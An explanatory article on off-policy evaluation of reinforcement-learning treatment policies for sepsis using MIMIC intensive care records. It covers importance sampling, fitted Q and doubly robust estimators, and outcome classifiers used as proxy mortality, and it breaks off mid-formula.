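# Estimating patient survival under a learned treatment policy from past records, with an outcome classifier in place of a simulator

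## What it means to judge a treatment policy from past records

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one way of making decisions would work, using data from decisions made in another way. It matters in medicine because researchers train algorithms to recommend treatments, using detailed hospital records of past treatments and outcomes. Developers want to know how many patients would survive if clinicians followed the resulting rule, but nobody has yet followed it, so their only evidence comes from patients whom clinicians treated according to their own judgement.

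Much of this work uses reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. Its most common example from intensive care is sepsis. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* (Smit, Krijthe and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 79 studies of treatments that change over time. Of the 31 that used reinforcement learning, 10 dealt with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, the two treatments at issue here.

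### Sepsis and the MIMIC databases

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection. The current definition, Sepsis-3, requires a suspected or documented infection and an acute rise of at least two points on the SOFA score, a scale of organ failure (*Sepsis-3 criteria in AmsterdamUMCdb*). In a typical year, at least 1.7 million adults in the United States develop sepsis, and at least 350,000 of them die in hospital or are discharged to hospice care, according to figures cited in *Reinforced Sequential Decision-Making for Sepsis Treatment* (Tamboli, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

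Intravenous fluids restore the volume of blood in circulation. Vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, which sepsis widens. Both can also do harm. Too much fluid, for example, can collect in the tissues and damage organs days later. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, chose these two treatments because they are central to care and because physicians disagree on when to give them and how much to give. Because of this disagreement, similar patients receive different doses, which lets researchers make some comparison between them.

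The records usually come from MIMIC, a family of de-identified databases from a single hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MIMIC-III covers 53,423 adult hospital admissions over more than a decade. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) introduced its successor, MIMIC-IV, which has since grown to 94,458 intensive care stays, according to *M3*, a description of a software tool for querying the database. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), a study of language models that recommend sepsis treatment, still takes its patients from MIMIC-III and divides their stays into four-hour steps, as most earlier studies did.

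### States, actions and rewards

The four-hour step is the first of several simplifications. Nurses and laboratories record measurements at irregular times, but the standard algorithms expect decisions at regular intervals, so researchers divide each stay into windows and average or sum the values in each one. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) list 13 earlier sepsis studies, 11 of which used four-hour windows. They trace this choice to the "AI Clinician", a system that Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018.

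The *state* is the description of the patient at one step. Raghu and colleagues used 47 numbers, among them age, heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory results. The way researchers build the state can change which treatments an algorithm recommends. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) sorted patients' measurements into 100 clusters, treated the cluster as the state and trained an algorithm to recommend treatments. When they repeated the clustering from different random starting points, the new recommendations matched the original ones only 26% of the time. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%.

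The *action* is the treatment over one step. Researchers sort the doses of each drug into five levels, where level 0 means none, and the combinations form a 5 by 5 grid of 25 possible actions. Many studies place the boundaries between levels at the quartiles of the doses that clinicians gave. Sun and Tang instead use clinically relevant cut-offs, which for a four-hour step are as follows.

| Level | Intravenous fluids over four hours | Highest vasopressor dose (micrograms per kg of body weight per minute) |
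|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | under 500 mL | under 0.08 |
| 2 | 500 to under 1,000 mL | 0.08 to under 0.20 |
| 3 | 1,000 to under 2,000 mL | 0.20 to under 0.45 |
| 4 | 2,000 mL or more | 0.45 or more |

Sun and Tang pair the patient's state at the end of one time window with the treatment given in the next. If both came from the same window, a blood pressure reading that a drug had already raised could be mistaken for part of the reason the clinician gave the drug.

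A *trajectory* is one patient's sequence of states and actions, ending in survival or death. In Sun and Tang's data, it covers up to 28 hours before the onset of sepsis and up to 52 hours after, or at most 20 four-hour steps. The *reward* is a number that scores each step. In most sepsis studies it is zero until the last step, when it is positive if the patient survives and negative or zero if the patient dies. Its size is arbitrary. Raghu and colleagues use plus or minus 15, and Tamboli and colleagues use plus or minus 1.

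### Two policies and their value

A policy is a rule that assigns a treatment, or a probability for each possible treatment, to every state. The *learned policy*, the one being evaluated, is the rule an algorithm extracted from the records. The *clinicians' policy* is the pattern of decisions that produced the records. No hospital has written it down, and physicians would not all treat the same patient the same way, so researchers have to estimate it as a set of probabilities. Sun and Tang do this by finding the recorded states most similar to a given state and counting how often each of the 25 actions followed.

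The *value* of a policy π is the total reward that a patient would collect on average if every treatment followed that policy:

V(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T],

where r₁ to r_T are the rewards at steps 1 to T, and E stands for the average over patients treated according to π. Suppose survival earns 100 and death earns 0. The value is then simply the percentage of patients who survive. Sun and Tang use this scale, and the clinicians' policy scores 94.09 in a cohort where 94.1% of patients lived.

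The value of the clinicians' policy is just the average of the recorded outcomes. The value of the learned policy is the average outcome the same patients would have had if that policy had chosen their treatment, and the records don't show those outcomes where the treatment would have been different.

### Why nobody can simply run the policy

In some fields, such as diabetes, a researcher can run the learned policy in a simulator and measure the results. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) tests learned policies in the UVA/Padova simulator, a clinical model of diabetes, and shows that they perform markedly worse there when their training data have been resampled into fixed time windows. Tamboli and colleagues point out that there is no such simulator for sepsis, one that takes a patient's current state and a treatment and returns the next state.

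A simulator can be trained on the records. *EHR-MPC* (2026) does this with a "digital twin", a model that generates a patient's likely course under a given treatment. ICU-Sepsis, a simulated decision problem used to benchmark algorithms that learn treatment policies, also derives from MIMIC-III, as *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) notes. But a model trained on records learns only from the treatments they contain, so its predictions about rarely used treatments are extrapolation. *EHR-MPC* also acknowledges that a policy that plans with the twin may score well in it merely by exploiting its particular dynamics.

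The other direct route is to try the policy on patients. Gottesman and colleagues rule this out as a first step, because clinicians do not want to experiment with patients' lives without some evidence that the new strategy may improve on current practice. In their own work, for example, a standard algorithm trained on the sepsis data tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients with the most severe organ failure. A trial is still the final test. In *From algorithms to action*, van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2024) recommend the cluster randomised trial, which randomly selects the groups of clinicians who get access to the algorithm. Such trials take a lot of time and money, and off-policy evaluation helps to decide which policies are worth testing this way.

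### Why held-out data can test a prediction but not a policy

To avoid overestimating how well a model performs, machine learning developers usually hold out part of the data, train the model on the rest, and compare its output with the correct answers in the held-out part. This works well for a model that predicts death, because the records show whether each held-out patient died or survived.

Past records can't show what would have happened if a patient had received the treatment a policy recommends instead of the one she was given. Suppose a patient received 300 mL of fluid and no vasopressor in her third four-hour window and later died, while the learned policy would have recommended 1,500 mL and a low dose of vasopressor. Whether she would have lived is unknown, because every later measurement was taken after the treatment she actually received. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential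 Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) states this limit formally: the data include later states and rewards only for the actions that decision-makers took. With 25 actions and 13 steps, the average length in the data of Gottesman and colleagues, there are about 1.5 billion billion possible treatment sequences, and each patient's record shows the outcome of only one.

High accuracy on held-out patients does not make a model reliable for judging a new treatment policy, because that accuracy was measured on patients treated as before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give an example from lung cancer. A model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, and a clinician who trusts it withholds palliative radiotherapy from them, believing they will not live long enough to benefit. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the decision harms the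 patients whom the treatment would have helped most. The model still passes a check after its introduction, because these patients do die early.

### Three conditions for any estimate

To estimate how a patient would have fared under a treatment they did not receive, a researcher has to use the outcomes of other patients who did receive it. Three conditions justify this. Wang and Tom (2026) state them in *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* in terms of potential outcomes, where Y*(a) is the outcome a patient would have had under the treatment sequence a, whether or not the patient received it.

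Treatments must be well defined, a condition statisticians call consistency. If a patient received the sequence a, the recorded outcome must equal Y*(a), however the patient came to receive it. For example, a litre and a half of fluid given in the first half hour and the same volume spread over four hours both count as level 3, although their effects may differ.

There must also be no unrecorded confounding. A confounder is a common cause of treatment and outcome, such as severity of illness. The condition, called exchangeability or sequential randomisation, holds if the choice of treatment at each step is independent of the potential outcomes among patients with the same recorded history. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) describes a violation in which clinicians often withdraw vasopressors because a dying patient has moved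 to comfort care, and the records do not label that decision.

The last condition is overlap, or positivity. Wang and Tom require every admissible treatment to have a probability above zero for every history that occurs. Judging one particular policy requires only that comparable patients sometimes received the treatments it recommends. The advice to leave the sickest patients almost untreated does not meet this condition, because none of the sickest patients in the data of Gottesman and colleagues went without treatment.

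Overlap is easier to check than confounding. A researcher can look for missing overlap by counting, but unrecorded confounders are by definition absent from the data. Gottesman and colleagues conclude that only knowledge of the disease and of clinical practice can justify assuming that the records include every confounder. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, a primer on these methods, likewise holds that statistical tests typically cannot fully settle such assumptions. For sepsis, *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) considers this assumption likely to fail in MIMIC-III, because clinicians probably acted on information that the database lacks.

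Of the 79 studies that Smit and colleagues reviewed, only seven mentioned all three conditions, and 54 neither mentioned overlap nor reported checking for it. These omissions were more common in studies that used reinforcement learning. Smit and colleagues think consistency is often plausible in intensive care, but that the other two conditions are more likely to fail.

### Why death rates from different papers do not compare

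Even the observed death rate, the baseline a learned policy must improve on, varies widely between studies of the same database. All four cohorts below come from MIMIC-III.

| Study | Patients or stays | Deaths | What counts as a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottesman and colleagues | 19,275 | 21% | within 90 days of admission to intensive care |
| Raghu and colleagues | 17,898 | 13.7% (test set) | in hospital |
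| Tamboli and colleagues | 19,614 | 9.6% | during the stay in intensive care |
| Sun and Tang | 18,377 | 5.9% | before discharge or the end of a trajectory of up to 80 hours |

Most of the spread probably reflects the length of follow-up, since a patient who leaves intensive care alive and dies a month later counts as a death in the first row and as a survivor in the third. Either choice is acceptable, but Raghu and colleagues preferred to count only deaths in hospital because too many unobserved factors can affect survival over three months. Patient selection also contributes to the spread, since Sun and Tang kept only stays long enough to fill at least one eight-hour window.

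A policy's estimated death rate means little without the clinicians' death rate in the same cohort. *Smart Imitator*, a method for learning from imperfect clinical decisions, reports an estimated death rate of 11.87% for its best sepsis policy, against 21.36% for the clinicians in the same data. In the cohort of Tamboli and colleagues, 11.87% would be higher than the clinicians' death rate.

### Two families of estimate

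*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) divides off-policy evaluation methods into roughly two classes. Methods in the first class average the recorded outcomes, giving more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the learned policy would have recommended. Methods in the second class fit a model to the records and use it to predict what would happen under the learned policy.

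*Intrinsically Efficient, Stable, and Bounded Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the characteristic weakness of each class. Reweighting is correct on average, but its estimates tend to vary greatly from one sample of patients to the next. Estimates from a model vary less, but if the model is wrong, no amount of data will bring them to the true value. A third class of methods combines reweighting with a model.

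Estimating survival with an outcome classifier is a model-based method. In PosNegDM, the system of Tamboli and colleagues, one model predicts the patient's next state, and a classifier trained on past patients labels that state as survival or death. The policy's proxy mortality is the share of patients the classifier labels as dying, and an error in either model can change it.

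## Estimating a policy's value by reweighting patients and fitting value models

Many sepsis studies estimate a policy's value without an outcome classifier. Komorowski and colleagues evaluated the AI Clinician by reweighting recorded outcomes, and later studies fitted models of future reward or combined the two approaches, as Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) describe in *Position*, a critical review of the field.

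### Importance sampling

An opinion pollster whose sample contains too few young people gives each young respondent extra weight. Importance sampling does the same for patients whose treatment resembled the learned policy's recommendations. The weight of one patient with T steps is

w = π(a₁|s₁)/μ(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/μ(a₂|s₂) × … × π(a_T|s_T)/μ(a_T|s_T),

where s_t and a_t are the patient's state and treatment at step t, π(a|s) is the probability that the learned policy gives treatment a in state s, and μ(a|s) is the probability that clinicians give it. If patient i has weight wᵢ and total reward Rᵢ, the estimate for N patients is

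V̂(π) = (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_N R_N) / N.

The formula contains no model of the disease. The probability of a whole trajectory depends on who chooses the treatments and how the patient's body responds to each one. The probability of each response to a given treatment is the same whoever chose it, so these probabilities cancel when we divide the trajectory's probability under one policy by its probability under the other. If the three conditions for causal estimates hold and the clinicians' probabilities are exactly right, the estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many samples of patients equals the true value.

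The reweighted estimate can vary widely from sample to sample. Most learned policies are deterministic, meaning they always recommend the same treatment in a given state, so a patient who received a different treatment at any step has a weight of zero. Suppose clinicians chose the recommended treatment half the time at every step. Each matching step multiplies the weight by 1/0.5 = 2, so a patient who matches over 13 steps has a weight of 2¹³ = 8,192. The chance of such a match is 1 in 8,192. Among 3,855 patients, the size of Gottesman and colleagues' test set, the expected number of complete matches is 0.47.

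Suppose survival earns 100 and death earns 0. About 62% of the time, no patient matches and the estimated survival rate is 0%. If exactly one patient matches and survives, the estimate is 8,192 × 100 / 3,855, or about 213%. The estimates average out to the true survival rate over many repetitions, but a researcher has only one set of records. The variance grows exponentially with the number of steps, according to *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation* (2018).

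Real stays differ in length, and short ones are more likely to match the policy at every step. Under the same assumption, a patient with four steps matches one time in 16. When Gottesman and colleagues evaluated their learned policy, on average only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a weight above zero. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 steps, compared with 13 in the whole dataset. They then tried the deterministic policy closest to existing practice, which always gives the treatment clinicians most often chose in that state. Only 167 patients matched it at every step, with an average stay of six steps. Any estimate based on these patients describes people who left intensive care, or died, within about a day.

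A policy that spreads its probability over several treatments keeps more patients in the estimate. Gottesman and colleagues recommend such policies for this reason, and because a clinician could choose among several options, each shown with a level of confidence.

### Weighted and per-decision versions

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

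V̂(π) = (w₁R₁ + … + w_N R_N) / (w₁ + … + w_N).

The result is a weighted average of recorded outcomes, so it can't be a survival rate of 213%. In the example above, one matching patient would give an estimate of 0% or 100%, and no matching patients would give no estimate. However, with few patients the estimate is biased towards the results of the clinicians' own policy. With a single patient, the weight cancels and the estimate is that patient's recorded outcome, whatever policy the researcher wants to evaluate. The bias shrinks as the number of patients grows.

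Per-decision importance sampling multiplies the reward at step t only by the ratios up to step t, because later treatments cannot change an earlier reward. This helps in diabetes, for example, where each glucose reading can earn a reward. It helps little in sepsis when the only reward comes at the end, because that reward is still multiplied by all the ratios. In Gottesman and colleagues' experiment, where survival earned +100 and death −100, the unweighted per-decision estimates were many orders of magnitude outside that range. They turned to the weighted version but warned that such instability should also reduce confidence in the weighted results.

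Under weighted per-decision importance sampling, a policy that never gives fluids or vasopressors appeared to be the best. The estimate uses only patients who received neither treatment, and these patients were less ill to begin with. In principle the weights should correct for this, since a very sick patient whom clinicians left untreated would have a large weight, but the data had no such patients to reweight. The never-treat policy also produces the U-shaped plots of death rate against dose difference that some studies use as evidence.

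*Learning from the Unseen* (2026) shows a milder form of the problem in MIMIC-III data. It compared always giving intravenous treatment with never giving it, on a scale based on the SOFA score where lower is better. One of its estimators, DRL, gave 66.3 for always treating (95% interval 63.8 to 68.8) and 67.2 for never treating (62.4 to 71.9), so it could not distinguish between two opposite policies. A new estimator, which allows for actions hidden from the records, gave 62.1 for always treating and 68.6 for never treating, with intervals that did not overlap.

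### Effective sample size

Counting the patients with a weight above zero works for a deterministic policy. If the policy gives every treatment some probability, every patient has some weight, but a handful may have nearly all of it. The usual measure is then the effective sample size that the statistician Leslie Kish proposed in 1965:

ESS = (w₁ + … + w_N)² / (w₁² + … + w_N²).

If all N patients have equal weights, the effective sample size is N. If one patient has all the weight, it is 1. Two patients with weights of 3 and 1 have an effective sample size of (3 + 1)²/(3² + 1²) = 16/10 = 1.6.

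*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, used a large registry but reports an effective sample size of only 93.6, or 0.21% of its 44,894 patients. The largest single weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴. The study cites 10% as a practical threshold for reliable estimates.

This can happen even when a policy is not unusual. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, a small neural network trained only to imitate clinicians had an effective sample size of 2.46 when evaluated on 500 MIMIC-III patients. The network's probabilities differed only slightly from the clinicians' estimated probabilities at each step, but the differences multiplied over the stay.

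### Why the clinicians' probabilities are themselves an estimate

Every weight has μ in its denominator, and researchers have to estimate μ by fitting a model to the records. Importance sampling may no longer be unbiased when μ is estimated.

This model's probabilities must be *calibrated*, even if it correctly predicts the most likely treatment. Among the cases where it gives a treatment a probability of 10%, clinicians should have chosen that treatment about 10% of the time. Small errors compound over successive steps. If clinicians chose a treatment half the time and the model estimates 40%, each matching step contributes a factor of 2.5 instead of 2. After 13 such steps, the weight is about 149,000 instead of 8,192, or 18 times too large. Weighted importance sampling removes an error that inflates all weights equally, but in practice the errors differ from patient to patient.

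Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, measured the effect of errors in the estimated probabilities in a simple artificial task where they knew the true ones. An agent moved around a two-dimensional map for 15 steps, with five possible moves at each step. An average error of only 0.06 in the estimated probabilities could make the estimate of the policy's value wrong by more than 50%.

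They then compared four models of clinicians' choices in sepsis by measuring each model's total variation distance from a reference, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. A neural network's distance was 0.213 for patients with low SOFA scores (0 to 4) and 0.426 for the sickest patients (14 to 23). A simpler method, which Sun and Tang also use, counts the treatments given to similar patients, and its distances were 0.129 and 0.199. The comparison somewhat favours this method, because the reference was also made by counting similar patients' treatments.

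A second test did not have this weakness. The researchers divided the records into two groups and used the second group to estimate the value of the clinicians' policy in the first. They could then check the estimate against the average reward in the first group. With a version of weighted importance sampling that compares only stays of equal length, the mean squared error for random groups was 2.48 for the similar-patients method and 4.04 for the neural network. When the groups differed in their use of vasopressors, the errors were 2.04 and 4.65.

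Rescaling a neural network's probabilities after training is an unreliable way to correct them. Luo and colleagues applied temperature scaling, a standard method that adjusts a model's confidence to match its accuracy, to their model of clinicians' choices. More probabilities ended up near 0 and 1, and the largest weights grew. The smallest probabilities affect the estimate most because they produce the largest ratios, and the model also tended to get them most wrong.

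Estimating the clinicians' policy can also help. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that an estimate of μ from the same data often gives a smaller error than the true μ. Suppose clinicians choose a treatment half the time but, by chance, chose it for 60% of the recorded patients. Basing the weights on 60% instead of 50% corrects for this chance difference. The danger for sepsis is therefore a model of the clinicians' policy that is badly wrong about rare treatments and very sick patients.

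### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation learns a function Q(s, a), the total future reward expected if a patient in state s receives treatment a now and the learned policy chooses every later treatment. It does not need the clinicians' treatment probabilities.

1. For the last step of each trajectory, take the recorded reward as the target.
2. For every earlier step, take as the target the reward at that step plus γ times the current estimate of Q in the patient's next state, averaged over the treatments the learned policy would give there. The discount factor γ is a number at or just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less.
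3. Fit a regression model, such as a neural network, that predicts the targets from the state and treatment at each recorded step.
4. Recompute the targets with the new model and fit again, until the values settle.

The policy's value is then the average, over all patients, of Q for the patient's first state and the treatment the learned policy would choose there. If the reward is 100 for survival and 0 for death, and γ is 1, this average is the predicted survival rate in percent.

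Importance sampling gives a weight of zero to the patient who received 300 mL of fluid when the learned policy would have recommended 1,500 mL. Fitted Q evaluation still uses her record, because the record shows what state followed a dose of 300 mL. To estimate the value of 1,500 mL in her state, it uses a regression fitted to data that include other patients who received that dose. Every step of every stay contributes, so the estimate varies much less from sample to sample than it does with importance sampling.

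The drawback of fitting a value model is bias. If few comparable patients received 1,500 mL, the regression extrapolates, and an error at one step enters the targets for earlier steps. Resampling the patients does not reveal this error, so a fitted estimate can be wrong even when its confidence interval is very narrow.

Gottesman and colleagues show how large the optimism can be, although they used a different fitted model. They built a model of the disease from the training records and computed the learned policy's value from it. With +100 for survival, −100 for death, γ = 0.95 and stays of 13 steps, a policy with death rate m has a value of roughly

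0.95¹³ × (100 × (1 − m) − 100 × m).

The 21% death rate under the clinicians corresponds to a value of about 30, and a death rate of zero to about 50. The model estimated the learned policy's value at about 70. To reach that value, every patient would have to survive and the average stay would have to fall from 13 steps to about seven.

### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust estimation starts from a fitted value model and uses reweighted outcomes to correct it. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* extended the idea from single decisions to sequences. In the form that *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives, the estimate for a patient in state s, who received treatment a and moved to state s′, is

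V_DR(s) = V̂(s) + ρ × [r + γ × V_DR(s′) − Q̂(s, a)].

V̂ and Q̂ are the model's predictions, r is the reward at this step, and ρ is the single-step ratio π(a|s)/μ(a|s). The part in brackets is the model's prediction error, which is what followed the treatment minus what the model predicted. The calculation runs backwards from the last step of the stay.

An example with a single decision shows why the method is called doubly robust. Suppose the model predicts that 80% of patients would survive on the recommended treatment, the true figure is 70%, and clinicians give that treatment half the time. Survival counts as 100 and death as 0. For a patient who received a different treatment, ρ is 0 and the estimate is the model's prediction, 80. For a patient who received the recommended treatment, ρ is 2, so the estimate is 80 + 2 × (100 − 80) = 120 if he survives and 80 + 2 × (0 − 80) = −80 if he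 dies. Since 70% of these patients survive, their estimates average 60. The average over both halves is 70, which is correct even though the model's prediction was wrong.

If the model is right but the clinicians' probabilities are wrong, the prediction errors still average to zero, whatever ratio multiplies them. The estimator therefore needs only one of the two to be correct. In certain settings its variance also reaches the Cramér-Rao bound, the smallest variance any unbiased estimator can have.

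If the value model and the estimated clinicians' probability are both wrong, the correction can make the estimate worse. Suppose the model again predicts 80 when the truth is 70, and the researcher puts the clinicians' probability at 10% when it is really 50%. The ratio is now 10, the treated patients average 80 + 10 × (70 − 80) = −20, and the overall estimate is 30. The doubly robust estimate is off by 40 points, compared with 10 for the uncorrected model.

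The sepsis experiment of Raghu and colleagues gave a similar result. With random groups, the fitted model alone had a mean squared error of 0.177, and the doubly robust correction added noise that raised the error to about 2. With groups that differed in vasopressor use, the model's error was 3.87, and the correction did not reduce it (3.90).

Researchers usually apply the weighted version, which divides the weights at each step by their sum. Gottesman and colleagues used it and got a fairly narrow range of values for the learned policy, mostly above the clinicians' value. But the model's values were too high, and part of that error carried over into the estimate. When they used weighted per-decision importance sampling, which involves no model, the learned policy no longer appeared better than the clinicians'.

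### Random treatment as a check on the estimators

A simple way to test an estimator is to have it score a policy that nobody would want. Luo and colleagues did this with more than 17,000 evaluation runs on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. They compared four reinforcement learning algorithms, a model that imitates clinicians, and five naive policies, including one that chooses treatments at random. They scored each policy with several estimators and under three rewards.

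One reward used NEWS2, a score that nurses use to detect deteriorating patients. Its totals were below zero, and higher was better. The clinicians averaged −4.39. Weighted importance sampling gave random treatment −3.84, which was better than the clinicians, the imitating model and three of the four trained algorithms. The doubly robust estimates were even less credible. They put all ten policies between −1.55 and −0.14, far above the clinicians. The top-ranked policy came from an algorithm whose recommendations hardly ever agreed with what clinicians had done, and the second-ranked policy always gives the highest doses.

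Luo and colleagues reason that clinicians should outperform rules that ignore the patient, so an estimator that gives such rules a higher value than clinicians is probably unreliable. However, in another of their comparisons, the trained algorithms generally beat the naive policies, and in some groups of patients one algorithm did better than the imitating model on nearly every measure. The best algorithm changed with the reward and the estimator, so a study that reports only one of each doesn't show whether its algorithm would have done best under other reasonable choices.

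They attribute part of the doubly robust estimator's failure to the reward. When the reward was −100 for death and +100 for survival, or −15 and +15, the fitted value model's largest errors were among its highest predictions, which suggests that it had not learned to predict who would survive. This matters for most sepsis studies, where survival is the main or only source of reward.

### Recent studies with two estimators

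Sepsis studies from 2025 and 2026 often report more than one estimator, partly in response to such findings, and the estimators do not always agree. Bansal and Sharma (2025), in *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care*, trained six algorithms on MIMIC-IV and scored them by weighted importance sampling and fitted Q evaluation. When only survival counted, the algorithm ranked fifth by weighted importance sampling ranked first by fitted Q evaluation. A model that imitates clinicians, which should be among the easiest to evaluate, ranked last by weighted importance sampling, with an estimate of 0.045 and an interval 0.824 wide. Its estimate by fitted Q evaluation was 0.529, almost level with the best, with an interval 0.003 wide.

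*Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU* also used both methods and found substantial variability, with overlapping intervals for the three algorithms it compared. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management* reports a learned policy that beat the clinicians on weighted importance sampling, fitted Q evaluation and weighted doubly robust estimation. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations, because the doubly robust estimate is built from the same components as the other two, and an unrecorded confounder can bias all three in the same direction.

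Some researchers now use the gap between estimators as a diagnostic. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* requires a policy's doubly robust and fitted Q estimates to differ by no more than 0.02. With an ordinary reward, they differed by 0.055, so the policy failed the check. Adjusting the reward for confounding reduced the gap to 0.007.

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* introduces a system called R-LLMC and reports the fullest set of diagnostics. A language model trained to imitate clinicians proposes eight treatments at each step, and a separate value model picks one. The reward is +1 for survival and −1 for death, with γ = 0.99, so every true value lies between −1 and 1. The table shows the estimates for the 500 test patients, of whom 15.2% died.

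| Policy | Doubly robust value (95% interval) | Fitted Q value | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.667 (0.644 to 0.691) | 0.567 | 500 |
| R-LLMC | 0.881 (0.762 to 0.968) | 0.685 | 1.9 |
| Language model without training on clinicians' decisions | 0.181 (−0.281 to 1.013) | 0.308 | 2.1 |
| Value-learning algorithm in the style of the AI Clinician | −0.517 (−0.695 to 1.105) | 0.646 | 1.0 |
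| Random treatment | −1.498 (−1.996 to 0.838) | 0.395 | 1.0 |

R-LLMC beat the clinicians by 0.214 on the doubly robust estimate, with a 95% interval of 0.091 to 0.300, and by 0.118 on fitted Q evaluation. It is the only policy in the table that beat them on both. Yet its effective sample size was 1.9, and one patient carried two-thirds of the total weight. To limit extreme weights, the researchers *clipped* the ratio at each step, keeping it between 1/20 and 20. This changed the ratio at 47% of the steps. Clipping reduces variance but adds some bias, although here the estimate without it was almost the same, at 0.877.

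Other rows of the table give reasons for caution. The estimate for random treatment is below −1, which would be impossible even if every patient died. The AI Clinician-style algorithm appears harmful under one estimator and better than the clinicians under the other. The estimate for R-LLMC itself, 0.881, is also very high. Stays in the test set averaged about ten steps, so if every patient survived a stay of that length, the value would be about 0.92. At that length, an estimate of 0.881 implies a death rate of only about 2%.

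The interval of 0.091 to 0.300 does not account for these problems. The researchers computed it by resampling the same 500 patients with the fitted models held fixed, so it omits the uncertainty from training them. They acknowledge this and the low effective sample size, and they do not present their values as changes in mortality.

They took a stricter approach with 571 patients from Peking University Third Hospital, 34% of whom died. They considered only vasopressor doses and mixed each policy with the clinicians' policy until the weights were spread widely enough. In the data used to set the mixture, the effective sample size had to be at least 10% of the patients at every step, and no patient could carry more than about a tenth of the weight. The mixed policies were closer to existing practice and easier to evaluate. R-LLMC's estimated gain in this group was 0.058, with a 95% interval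 from −0.043 to 0.172, which includes zero.

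## How an outcome classifier stands in for patient survival

When a policy departs from clinicians' practice, reweighting leaves very few patients to evaluate it with. For R-LLMC, the effective sample size was 1.9. An outcome classifier that labels predicted states needs no weights, so every test patient counts equally.

Tamboli and colleagues say they used this method for PosNegDM because, without a simulator, it is hard to estimate how a learned policy would change mortality, and they had a classifier that predicted survival with high accuracy. They also argue that a model can copy clinicians' treatments closely without lowering mortality, so measuring agreement with clinicians isn't enough.

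### Training the classifier

The researchers split their MIMIC-III trajectories at random. The training set has 13,730 patients, of whom 1,319 died. The test set has 5,884 patients, of whom 563 died (9.6%).

The classifier is a neural network with five fully connected layers of 64 units. It takes one patient state as input and predicts survival or death. It is trained on recorded states, each paired with that patient's outcome. A prediction of death means that the state resembles those of patients who did not survive, not that the patient has died by that step.

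Tamboli and colleagues do not say whether they trained the classifier on every state of a stay or only on the last one. The choice matters because a patient who dies on the fourth day may look much like a survivor on the first. Their input features also include the number of days the patient spent in intensive care. If this is the total for the whole stay, the classifier uses information that is not available during treatment.

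Deaths make up less than a tenth of the training set, so a network can score well by rarely predicting one. To offset this, the researchers added synthetic deaths using Borderline SMOTE. Ordinary SMOTE takes a state from a patient who died, finds a similar state from another patient who died, and places a new point at random on the line between them. If one state has a heart rate of 100 and a lactate level of 4, and the other has 120 and 6, a point a quarter of the way along has 105 and 4.5. The borderline version starts only from deaths that lie mostly among survivors, where the two groups are hardest to separate. The added deaths help the network recognise real ones, but they also make it predict death more readily than the true rate justifies, unless this is corrected afterwards.

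The finished classifier correctly labelled 96.7% of the test set, in which 90.4% of patients survived. The researchers then froze its weights and used it for everything that followed.

### Predicting the next state

PosNegDM's treatment model builds on the Decision Transformer, a neural network that predicts the next treatment from a patient's past states, past treatments and a target for the total future reward. Tamboli and colleagues extended it to also predict the patient's next state, and called the result DualSight. Its input covers three time steps, or 12 hours of the patient's stay.

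DualSight is trained jointly to predict the recorded next state accurately, to choose the clinicians' treatments for patients who survived and avoid those given to patients who died, and to predict states that the frozen classifier labels as survival. The classifier used to evaluate the policy therefore also helps to train it.

### Two ways of counting deaths

Let f be the next-state model, and let c(s) be 1 if the classifier labels state s as death and 0 if it does not. The *step-by-step* count gives a proxy mortality of

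M̂_step = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxₜ c(f(sᵢₜ, aᵢₜ)),

where sᵢₜ and aᵢₜ are the state and treatment of patient i at step t, and N is the number of patients. The maximum over t is 1 if the classifier labels any of the predicted states as death, so a single such label is enough to count the patient as dead. The headline results use the last ten steps of each trajectory, which gives the classifier up to ten chances to be wrong about each patient.

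The *complete-trajectory* count uses only the patient's first recorded state. The model generates ten treatments and ten states in a row, each from its own previous output:

M̂_full = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxₖ c(ŝᵢₖ), for k from 1 to 10,

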